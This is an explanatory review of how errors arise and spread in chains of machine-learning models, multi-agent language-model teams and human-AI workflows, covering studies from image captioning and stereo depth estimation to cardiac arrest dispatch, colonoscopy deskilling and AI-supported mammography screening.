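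The team wanted to know which model the designers should improve first. They could not tell by inspecting the mistakes, because each model works on the output of the one before. In one case, the caption mentioned a blender that was not in the photograph. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score, the Language Model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the Reranker had selected that sentence despite the low score. Each model contributed to the mistake, but the team could not determine how much.

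Building better versions of all three models would have taken a long time, so the team paid people to imitate them. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, corrected the output of one model at a time:

- For the detector, they looked at the photograph and added or removed objects and activities.
- For the Language Model, they marked sentences that were clumsy or described unlikely situations. They did this without the photograph, because the model does not have it either.
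- For the Reranker, they looked at the photograph with the ten highest-ranked captions and picked up to three that fitted best.

The team put the corrected output back into the program, ran the remaining models unchanged, and asked workers to rate the new captions. Doing this for all three models on 1,000 photographs cost $1,850.

| Model repaired | Satisfactory captions | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
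| None | 57.8% | |
| Visual Detector | 68.0% | 18% |
| Language Model | 59.3% | 3% |
| Caption Reranker | 73.6% | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% |

Improving the Reranker helped more than improving the detector, contrary to what the designers had assumed. One reason is that the Reranker acts last, so no later model can undo its repair. The method also favours the Reranker somewhat, because people both chose the captions and rated them. The 27% is therefore closer to an upper limit on what a better program would achieve than to a forecast. Even human choice could not fix every caption, because for 19.2% of the photographs most workers found none of the ten candidates suitable.

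Some repairs made the captions worse. When workers corrected only the detector's list of activities, the share of satisfactory captions fell from 57.8% to 57.1%, but this difference of seven photographs in 1,000 could easily be chance. Individual cases are stronger evidence. One photograph showed a teddy bear wearing glasses, and the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers removed the computer from the list, the new caption was worse than the original. It described a person, because the Language Model rated a teddy bear in glasses as too unlikely.

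The gains from repairing each of the three models separately add up to 27.5 percentage points, and repairing all three together gained 29.1, so on average the repairs barely cancelled or reinforced each other. The entanglement was clear in particular captions but hardly visible in the overall score, so a hospital or carmaker that monitors only the average could miss it.

### Self-defeating improvements

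Nushi and colleagues left the later models unchanged after each repair. In practice, developers could retrain those models to adapt to the better input. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, found that this retraining is not always enough.

They call an update a self-defeating improvement if it lowers the error of an upstream model on that model's own test but raises the error of a downstream model on its own test, even after retraining. Let u be the upstream model, w the downstream model, and u′ and w′ their new versions. If L is the test error, then

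L(u′) < L(u), but L(w′) > L(w)

The definition assumes that developers train the models separately. If one team could train the whole chain together, errors at the end could help correct the first model. Wu and colleagues argue that this is often impractical because a cloud company may own one of the models, teams may retrain at different intervals, and a single model may supply hundreds of others with conflicting needs. They acknowledge that a better upstream model often helps the models that use it.

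A simple example shows how an improvement can do harm. Suppose a car estimates the distance to a pedestrian by averaging two estimates. One is 2 m too high and the other 2 m too low:

(+2 − 2) / 2 = 0

The average is exactly right. If an engineer corrects only the first estimate, the error becomes

(0 − 2) / 2 = −1

The car now places the pedestrian 1 m too close, although one of its inputs is better and the other is no worse. The averaging step in this example is fixed. If the car learned how to combine the estimates, retraining could solve the problem by giving all the weight to the corrected one. Wu and colleagues call an improvement self-defeating only if retraining does not solve the problem it causes.

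To explain how that can happen, they split the downstream model's error into parts. Four levels of error are needed:

- R₀ is the lowest error that any method could reach on the downstream task.
- R₁ is the lowest error that any downstream model could reach using this upstream model's output.
- R₂ is the lowest error that the chosen type of downstream model could reach with that output.
- R₃ is the error of the downstream model that the developers actually trained.

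The avoidable error is then

R₃ − R₀ = (R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂)

The terms on the right are the upstream error, the approximation error and the estimation error. If an update makes the downstream model worse, at least one of them must have grown.

Upstream error grows when the new output is less useful for the downstream task, even to the best possible downstream model. Suppose an image model distinguishes cats from dogs, and a second model uses its output to identify breeds of dog. An update might separate cats from dogs better by giving all dogs the same output. Retraining the second model would not help, because its input would no longer contain any information about breed.

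Approximation error grows when the information is present but the downstream model is too simple to use it. In Wu and colleagues' illustration, the upstream model places each example at a point on a plane, and the downstream model separates two classes with a straight line. Updating the upstream model moves the points closer to their true positions but makes the boundary between the classes curved, so no straight line fits it well.

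Estimation error grows when the downstream model is flexible enough but has too little data. In a similar illustration, six training examples are enough for it to find the simple boundary that suited the old upstream model, but not the more complicated one that suits the new model.

When a downstream model uses two upstream models, part of the upstream error is compatibility error, which depends on how well the two complement each other. An invented example with 100 infants, 50 of them infected, shows why retraining the downstream model may not help. Check A flags 40 infected infants and no healthy ones, so its accuracy is 90%. Check B flags only 20 infected infants and no healthy ones, so its accuracy is 70%, but its 20 include the ten that A misses. An alarm that sounds when either check flags an infant is right about all 100. The supplier of B replaces it with a model that gives the same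 answers as A. This raises B's accuracy to 90% but lowers the alarm's from 100% to 90%. Retraining the alarm cannot restore the lost accuracy, because both checks now give it the same information.

### The test on driving images

Wu and colleagues looked for the effect in a system of the kind a self-driving car might use. Two cameras side by side photograph the road. A nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one, and engineers call this shift the disparity. A learned model estimates the disparity at each point, and a fixed formula converts it to depth:

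depth = C / disparity

C is a constant that depends on the cameras. The system turns the depths into a three-dimensional point cloud. Separate learned models then detect cars and pedestrians in the cloud.

The team trained two versions of the disparity model, the original to minimise errors in depth and the replacement to minimise errors in disparity. They had chosen to test this model by its average disparity error, which fell from 1.28 with the original to 1.21 with the replacement.

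The same disparity error causes a much larger depth error for distant objects. Suppose, for illustration, that C is 400. An object 10 m away then has a disparity of 40, and one 40 m away has a disparity of 10. If the model underestimates both by 1, the formula gives 400/39 ≈ 10.3 m and 400/9 ≈ 44.4 m, which are errors of 0.3 m and 4.4 m. The original model's training therefore penalised mistakes about distant objects heavily, while the replacement's did not. The replacement reduced the disparity error from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 m, but increased it from about 1.1 to 1.2 beyond 20 m.

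The researchers then retrained two types of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on the output of each disparity model. The table shows the detectors' average precision for three-dimensional detection, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds more objects and makes fewer false detections.

| Task | Detector | Original disparity model | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
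| Cars | Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, training at all distances | Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, training at all distances | Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Pedestrians, training within 20 m only | Point-RCNN | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Pedestrians, training within 20 m only | Frustum PointNet | 44.10 | 46.14 |

Both designs became slightly worse at finding cars. Wu and colleagues attribute this to upstream error, because the replacement is less accurate for objects that are fairly far away, as most cars are. The loss is small compared with the possible improvement, since Point-RCNN scored 68.06 with the true disparities. The published results give one score per combination without a margin of error. The two detectors also use the same pair of disparity models, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent results would be.

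Neither detector improved on pedestrians, although both should have, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 m, where the replacement is more accurate. Point-RCNN's score fell by almost seven points. Frustum PointNet's score stayed level in three dimensions but fell from 50.49 to 48.29 when the researchers scored positions as seen from above.

Wu and colleagues suspected that the problem came from training the detectors on data that included distant pedestrians, whose point clouds had become noisier. When they trained the detectors only on pedestrians within 20 m, replacing the disparity model improved the scores of both designs. The new model had therefore already been supplying more useful information about nearby pedestrians, but the detectors had failed to learn from it. In the error decomposition, the likely cause was approximation or estimation error.

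This reversal is good evidence for the explanation but a poor remedy for Point-RCNN. The model's new score of 34.20 is no better than its original 34.42, while Frustum PointNet gained about three points over its original score. A carmaker would also have to stop training on distant pedestrians, whom a car on a fast road needs to detect.

The experiment shows that an update can pass its own test and still weaken the detectors that depend on it. It does not show how often this happens, because it covered one pair of disparity models and not a sample of the updates that companies release. These scores also do not give a collision rate, because a car photographs the same pedestrian many times, may carry other sensors, and does not need to brake for everyone it detects.

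### Teams of language models

Developers now build chains from large language models, which generate text in response to text. An agent is a program in which such a model plans and takes actions, such as searching the web or running code. In a multi-agent system, several agents exchange messages. For example, one might design a piece of software, another write it and a third test it. The messages are mostly ordinary prose, so each handover has even less of a specification than those in the captioning program.

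Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined seven such systems. Six of them, running on GPT-4o and Claude 3 models, failed between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. The tasks differed, from mathematics problems to repairing software, so the rates do not rank the systems. In the version of April 2025, the team analysed more than 200 transcripts, which averaged over 15,000 lines each, and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

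- Specification issues made up 41.8% of the failures. Examples are an agent that departs from the task description or repeats a finished step.
- Misalignment between agents made up 36.9%. Examples are ignoring another agent's message and failing to ask for clarification.
- Weak verification made up 21.3%. Examples are stopping too early and checking a result incompletely.

Three people labelled the same transcripts, and their agreement was initially 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After several rounds of rewriting the definitions, it reached 0.88, so other researchers can probably apply the categories consistently.

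Cemri and colleagues, citing Perrow and the high-reliability researchers, argue that many of the failures come from the way developers organise the agents, and conjecture that better language models will not be enough to remove them. The counts alone cannot establish this, because a single agent can also repeat a step or depart from its instructions. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), an analysis of 900 transcripts, found language models replacing missing items with plausible alternatives and guessing the structure of a database instead of inspecting it, mistakes that a single agent can make.

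Another drawback of studying failed runs is that it leaves out successful ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer. If agents ignored each other just as often in successful runs, this would explain little about the failures. Perrow noticed the same problem in accident investigations. To find out what the interaction between agents contributes, researchers need to compare the team with a single agent on the same tasks, or introduce an error and track it.

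### One agent against several

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared teams of agents with a single agent in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Each combination had the same tools and instructions and a matched computing budget, so a team could not do better merely by using more computation.

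The effect of adding agents depended mainly on the task. On financial analysis, which agents can divide among themselves, a team with a coordinator scored 0.631 on average, compared with 0.349 for a single agent. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every team scored below the single agent's 0.568, and a team whose members worked separately scored 0.170. The transcripts suggest that teams did worse because they divided the work unnecessarily and spent much of their budget on messages. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A team gave these three jobs to different agents, although two of the jobs didn't need a separate agent.

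The study's most striking figures need care. Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked separately, and only 4.4-fold in teams where a coordinator checked the members' work. These figures estimate the extra computing effort that coordination failures caused. They are not counts of wrong answers. For wrong answers, the researchers divide the team's error rate by the single agent's:

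A = (1 − team's success rate) / (1 − single agent's success rate)

By this measure, teams made about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many errors as a single agent, but the ratio varied more widely between individual tasks. If the average scores above are treated as success rates, the separate workers in Minecraft made 0.830 / 0.432 ≈ 1.9 times as many errors as a single agent, and the coordinated team in finance made 0.369 / 0.651 ≈ 0.6 times as many.

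The coordinator's advantage gives some support to those who trust an added check, but only on certain tasks. The same coordinator halved the score in Minecraft, from 0.568 to 0.282, and results on a test of command-line work were also worse with one. Perrow's warning that a safeguard adds its own complications fits those results better. Kim and colleagues correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of held-out cases. But their statistical model explained only a little over a third of the variation in scores, so it is more useful for choosing between structures than for predicting how well any of them will work.

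### Planting an error and following it

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in teams of agents with six different structures, including a simple sequence, a vote and a debate. The teams answered questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. They answered each question twice under otherwise identical conditions, once without and once with a false statement in the input. The agents used three Qwen language models, two fairly small and one large.

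Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the language model, when all the agents that used the shared input received the false statement, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. The other agents therefore usually kept one agent's error from changing the result, but they gave much less protection against an error they all shared, because their checks were no longer independent.

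The structure also affected how much a shared error reduced accuracy. With the older of the small models, accuracy fell from 0.38 to 0.08 in a mesh, where many agents exchange messages, and from 0.34 to 0.28 in a structure with rounds of feedback. The mesh was slightly more accurate without the error, so anyone choosing between the two by an ordinary accuracy test would have picked the more fragile design.

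Other work helps to explain how a message can gain force as it travels. For *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers planted an error in the instructions of the first agent and counted how many agents had taken it up after each message. In a chain, the number rose one step at a time. Where an agent hears from several others, repetition makes it more likely to adopt the error. If each message has an independent 30% chance of passing the error on, an invented figure, the chance after three such messages is

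1 − (1 − 0.3)³ ≈ 66%

Three agents that repeat one mistake can thus look like three sources that agree. Mutual criticism had a similar effect in a forecasting experiment described in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), where a correct minority forecast disappeared under pressure to agree. In another case from that paper, a sequence of agents produced a confident probability because the later stages never checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance. Agents also often skipped checks in *The Collaboration Tax* (2026). In one group of failed runs, the most frequent theme, with 109 descriptions, was an agent moving before it had confirmed the layout of a puzzle.

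Formatting errors are easier to stop than errors of content. *MASLab* (2025) examined an unusually bad case, a system called AgentVerse running on a Qwen model. Wrongly formatted responses caused 53% and 57% of its failures on two of the tests. Developers can specify a format, so ordinary software can reject a response that doesn't follow it and request another. The same software would accept a false statement in the right format. *MAESTRO* (2026), which presents a set of tools for testing multi-agent systems, confirms that runs with wrong results often finish without any error signal.

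The failures in these tests were wrong answers, lost games and bad forecasts. Estimating injuries from a 16-point fall on HotpotQA would require knowing how often such errors enter a system in real use, what the system controls, and whether a person checks its output. None of the experiments measured these things.

### Whether stronger models reduce the failures

Stronger models complete more tasks, but the experiments do not show that using them makes a chain safe from shared errors. In Kim and colleagues' study, average scores rose steadily with the model's general ability, but adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. For a developer with a strong model, the simplest way to avoid coordination failures may be to use one agent.

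Yu and colleagues' largest model had the highest accuracy in every structure when the input was sound, but it still lost 21 to 33 points with a shared false statement. This suggests that its better normal performance did not protect it from bad input. The size of the loss does not show that it was less robust than the small models, because a system that starts with more correct answers has more to lose. The older small model's accuracy fell from 0.38 to 0.08, a loss of almost four-fifths of its correct answers.

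If every agent receives the same false statement, the team may fail simply because each agent would have failed alone, so the test does not isolate the effect of interaction. The small losses after an error in one agent are better evidence of how mistakes spread between agents, and they leave little room for a stronger model to improve.

Cemri and colleagues' conjecture that better models will not be enough therefore remains open. They tried clearer roles and a different organisational structure, and report an improvement of 15.6% for ChatDev, a system that imitates a software company. They considered this too little to make ChatDev reliable. Their models date from 2024, and the newest in Kim and colleagues' main comparison are GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yu and colleagues had access to the much stronger GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 but used them only to judge how well other models could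 score errors. They could have tested how a team built from those stronger models would handle a planted error, but did not.

### Locating the faulty step

Developers of systems built from language models again face Nushi and colleagues' original problem of deciding which part to repair. People can often, but not always, find the step where a run went wrong. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with experience in software development all chose the same step in 73.9% of cases, and at least two agreed in 95.9%. Programs are less reliable at this task. *MAESTRO* found that language models asked to explain the same failures gave different causes.

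Yu and colleagues tried to work from the parts to the whole. They measured how strongly each agent's output changes when its input changes, and then combined the measurements according to the order in which messages travel. In the simplest case, with one type of error and three agents in a row, the calculation is

change in final output = m₃ × m₂ × m₁ × change in first input

If the three agents multiply an error by 0.8, 0.5 and 1.2 (invented figures), 48% of it reaches the end. The first two agents dampen the error and the third amplifies it. When messages can take several routes, the calculation adds their contributions. The full method also accounts for one type of error turning into another, such as a false statement that leads to an irrelevant answer.

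The new method's predictions ranked the test conditions well, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.85 between predicted and measured effects. A formula that went straight from input to final output, ignoring the team's structure, reached 0.36 to 0.58. The new method was only slightly better at predicting the size of an effect, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the formula. The measurements depend on a language model's judgement of how much two texts differ, and the researchers' check of that judge does not cover the scoring behind these predictions.

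Even so, tests of each agent, together with a diagram of their connections, predicted much of an error's effect on the whole team, although that effect did not follow from any single agent. This counts against McDermid and colleagues' claim that knowing the parts and their interactions is not enough to foresee an emergent property. It is a mild test of that claim, because the team had only a few agents answering quiz questions, and such agents do not tire or change the rules.

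How much of a chain an assessor needs to follow probably depends on the chain's shape. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a method that uses a transcript to estimate which agents have made errors. In sequential systems, tracking risk over several steps raised the method's AUC by only 0.03, so individual handovers apparently already provided much of the useful warning.

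Yu and colleagues also used their method to choose repairs. They disabled selected agents, then used the method to choose only one whose instructions they would restore. This raised accuracy from 0.17 to 0.31, compared with 0.32 for the intact system. In a separate test with one disabled agent, the method found the right agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for picking the agent whose output had changed most. The researchers had introduced these faults themselves and knew where they were. If several models each contribute a little to a mistake, as in the blender example, there may be no single step to restore.

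## Trials and studies in which people are part of the process

The experiments on chains of models ended with a caption, a detection score or an answer. In a hospital, a person usually reads the output and decides what to do. In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) complain that safety assurance often focuses on overall performance figures and neglects the people and organisations around the technology. Studies of emergency dispatchers, users of updated models, colonoscopists and radiologists help show when a model's accuracy is reflected in the final result.

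### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops outside a hospital, a bystander can start chest compressions, but often only if the emergency dispatcher realises what has happened and gives instructions. Copenhagen's ambulance service tried a model meant to help dispatchers recognise these calls. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, one neural network turns the speech into text, and a classifier then predicts whether the call concerns a cardiac arrest. The tool recalculates the probability of cardiac arrest every second and can display an alert once it passes a threshold, but it gives no reasons for its predictions.

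*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of the alerts, run from September 2018 to December 2019. In that time the software processed 169,049 calls, 1,110 of them about cardiac arrests confirmed by a national registry. The model recognised more of the arrests than the dispatchers did, but it also raised many more false alarms.

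| | Dispatchers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests recognised (sensitivity) | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Other calls correctly ruled out (specificity) | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Suspected arrests that were real | 55.8% | 17.8% |

To measure the effect of the alerts, a program randomly split the calls that the model had flagged into two groups. In one group the dispatcher saw the alert, and in the other the software recorded it but kept it hidden. A dispatcher who saw an alert could ignore it or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician.

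The researchers then removed the false alerts and some other calls, such as those in which a bystander had already started resuscitation. Among the remaining 654 arrests, dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) with alerts and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without, a difference that could easily be chance. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups. If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised the other 22 arrests in the alert group and reacted about 20 seconds sooner.

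The trial does not rule out a modest benefit. A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 percentage points worse to 6.8 points better. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a ten-point difference, but an improvement that large was impossible because dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests.

The dispatchers did so well because the trial included only calls that the model had flagged. Across all 1,110 arrests, dispatchers recognised 77.5%. The two figures cover somewhat different sets of calls, but the gap suggests that the dispatchers and the model tended to miss the same arrests. As with the two sepsis checks that miss the same infants, the second check then adds less than its own accuracy suggests. Even if dispatchers had acted on every flag, they would have recognised only 54 more arrests across the two groups, about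 5% of the 1,110.

The trial had other weaknesses. The servers were too small, so about a quarter of the service's calls never reached the model. The same dispatchers handled both groups of calls and might have learned from the alerts they saw, which would make the groups more alike. The researchers also concede that they should have taught the dispatchers more about the model. They measured recognition and the start of resuscitation instructions, but did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

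### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is another name for the alarm fatigue that led the sepsis team to limit its alarms. The conditions for it existed in Copenhagen because cardiac arrests make up less than 1% of emergency calls. The rates in the table imply approximately

1,110 × 0.850 ≈ 943 true alerts

167,939 × 0.026 ≈ 4,366 false alerts

943 / (943 + 4,366) ≈ 17.8%

More than four out of five alerts were therefore false, even though the model correctly ruled out 97.4% of the other calls. For half the alerts to be real at the same sensitivity, the model would have had to flag only about 0.56% of those other calls instead of 2.6%.

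Blomberg and colleagues estimate that obeying every alert would also have led to 1,519 more ambulance dispatches, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra dispatches for each additional arrest recognised. Some ambulance services might accept this increase, but a dispatcher deciding whether to act on a single alert knows only that it is probably false.

Alert fatigue could explain these results, but the trial did not test for it. A test could have compared dispatchers' responses at different thresholds, or early and late in the trial. The dispatchers may also have ignored alerts because the tool gave no reasons or because they had too little training with it.

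People can fail to benefit from a model even when it raises no alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a randomised trial in which physicians diagnosed written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now an old model, and written cases omit much of what happens with a patient, but the physicians in the trial got almost no benefit from a model that scored higher than they did.

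### Updates that users have not learned

People who work with a model for long enough learn where it tends to be right. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, point out that an update can make this knowledge wrong, so a more accurate model can lead to worse decisions.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model advises a doctor on 60 common cases and 40 rare ones. It is right on all the common cases but only 20 of the rare ones. The doctor learns to accept its advice on common cases and to check it on rare ones. If her checks correct every error, the number of right decisions is

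60 + 40 = 100

The supplier then releases an update that is right on 54 of the common cases and 34 of the rare ones. The model's accuracy rises from 80% to 88%. But if the doctor keeps her habits, the number of right decisions falls to

54 + 40 = 94

A doctor who checked everything would still be right every time, and one who never checked would improve from 80 to 88. In this example, the update harms only the doctor who had learned when to trust the old version.

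Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if it agrees with users' earlier experience. One measure of this is the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right. If the update in the example is still right on the 20 rare cases that the old model got right, its compatibility is 74 out of 80, or 92.5%.

The problem resembles the self-defeating improvements in chains of models, with the doctor in place of the downstream model. Developers can retrain a downstream model before they release an update, but a doctor may learn about the new errors only after they harm patients. She may not notice even then, because the errors are in the cases she no longer checks.

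Using data from three high-stakes fields, the researchers found that standard machine learning methods do not produce compatible updates. This is unsurprising, since training normally aims to reduce the total number of errors, regardless of which cases they occur in. The proposed remedy adds a penalty for new errors, meaning errors on cases the old model got right. In simplified form, training then minimises

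all errors + λ × new errors

A larger λ keeps the new model closer to what users expect but usually reduces its accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by adapting the penalty to each user. The improvement was about 4% for some groups of users and 60% for another.

The finding about standard methods concerns the models, but the harm to a team also depends on how its members use the advice and how quickly they notice a change. A supplier could reduce the risk by telling users which kinds of cases the new version handles worse, although this requires testing both versions on the same cases.

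### Colonoscopy without the software

Users can also change while the model stays the same. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious areas on the live image. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, the software raised the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

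*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI software in the three months before four Polish centres introduced it and the three months after. The centres introduced the software in late 2021 for a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. The comparison left out each centre's first 100 examinations with the new arrangement. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

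The adenoma detection rate in examinations without the software fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a decline of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the software caused the whole decline, doctors working without it would miss an adenoma in 60 more patients per 1,000.

Hospitals rely on doctors to notice what the software misses and to manage without it when it is off. If regular use makes doctors search less well, both safeguards weaken, but a test of the software alone would show no change.

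A randomised trial could also be misleading. With the software on, the Polish doctors' detection rate was 25.3%, which was 2.9 points higher than without it in the same months but 3.1 points lower than their original rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit because using the software had made doctors in the control groups worse. Zhou (2025) replies in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for other specialists, that one would first need to know whether those doctors had used it.

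The 25.3% rate with the software on is also a reason to doubt that loss of skill explains the decline. If the software usually helps and nothing else had changed, that rate should have been above 28.4%. Doctors may have become worse even with the software's help, or patients in the later months may have had fewer adenomas to find. The difference between the two rates is also small enough to be due to chance.

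### What else changed in Poland

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the software from other changes in the same months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, during the study. The centres used the freed capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations, with and without the software, rose from 795 before it was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that doctors may have had less time or been more tired. He adds that new technology often changes how people work in other ways.

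Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, so the adjustment may have missed important differences. The study also has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest declines, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

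A comparison with similar centres that had not introduced the software would have helped, because the suspension of screening should have affected them too. Without one, the study is a good reason to investigate but weak evidence that the software caused the decline. In their reply to letters about the study, the researchers describe it as designed to generate hypotheses. Harm to patients is also uncertain, because the number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed almost the same.

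### Automation complacency and loss of skill

Even if the software did cause the decline, there are at least two possible explanations. One is automation complacency, in which people watch less carefully because they expect a machine to catch problems. Another is loss of skill, in which they become less able to do the task themselves. A complacent doctor could search well again after a reminder, but one who had lost skill would need practice.

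The evidence for complacency comes mostly from experiments. Budzyń and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less when they used detection software, and a mammography study in which readers found fewer cancers when they expected software support. A well-known example outside medicine is the safety driver in Tempe, Arizona, who was not watching the road before a test car killed a pedestrian.

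A related problem is automation bias, in which people follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong suggestions made people much less accurate at reading mammograms. In another study, wrong advice misled even physicians with training in AI, so telling users that a model makes mistakes probably won't prevent this.

Complacency does not fully explain the Polish result, because the software was off during the examinations. The doctors may have kept the habit of waiting for it to mark something. Osmani also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose real skill within three months.

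van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, suggest that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. This is safe, they argue, only if hospitals preserve the ability to work without the software. They recommend regular practice with it off and separate checks of performance with and without it.

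In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report a Norwegian trial in which they looked for lasting effects of using detection software. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with the software, and recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The rates for the three periods were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% among the six experienced doctors, and 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3% among the seven less experienced ones. Only the less experienced group's gain while using the software was statistically significant, and the researchers found no sign of lasting improvement or decline.

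Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may have been temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year study by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, counts against this explanation. Only half the examination rooms at one centre had the software, so doctors were still using it when the researchers measured their performance without it, yet detection without the software did not decline.

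Neither study settles whether using AI causes lasting loss of skill. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it. In Okumura's study, ordinary learning over three years could have hidden some loss of skill. There is even less evidence on trainees. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of randomised trials, none of the trials tested trainees in a later period without AI. The Norwegian trial did, but three of its seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Overall, the evidence for complacency is stronger than the evidence for lasting loss of skill, but it comes mainly from experiments, not from measured harm to patients.

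### Breast screening redesigned around a model

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) changed the process itself, whereas the dispatchers and colonoscopists received a new tool for a job that otherwise stayed much the same. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. In MASAI, according to Lund University, software gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that a score of 1 to 9 led to one reading and a score of 10 to two. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

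A person therefore still read every woman's images, and the second readings went to the examinations most likely to show cancer. The trial assigned 53,043 women to this process and 52,872 to standard reading (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). The final paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), compares interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

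| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sánchez reports in a review that the redesigned process found more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The trial also met its aim of showing that interval cancers were not unacceptably more frequent. It does not establish that they became less frequent. News outlets such as ecancer reported a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

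The gain in sensitivity needs similar care. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Working back from the rates gives about

340 / (340 + 82) ≈ 81% with AI

264 / (264 + 93) ≈ 74% with standard reading

Screening with AI found about 75 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so many of the additional cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. It did find fewer invasive interval cancers in the AI group (75 compared with 89).

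MASAI is good evidence that added complexity does not always add risk. The new process had an additional model, a threshold, two possible routes and a software supplier, yet it found more cancers without more false alarms. However, it was simpler in one respect, because most examinations had one reading instead of two.

The result is easier to reconcile with Perrow's theory because screening is not tightly coupled. Nobody needs to act within minutes, and a radiologist can look at an image again. The result also fits Leveson's view that an added control helps when designers plan it as part of the whole system.

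The design may explain why the model's accuracy led to better results here but not in Copenhagen. A MASAI score changed the number of readers whether or not a particular radiologist trusted it, while an alert in Copenhagen had no effect unless the dispatcher acted on it within seconds. But the tasks are very different, and MASAI tested the scores and the marks together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed.

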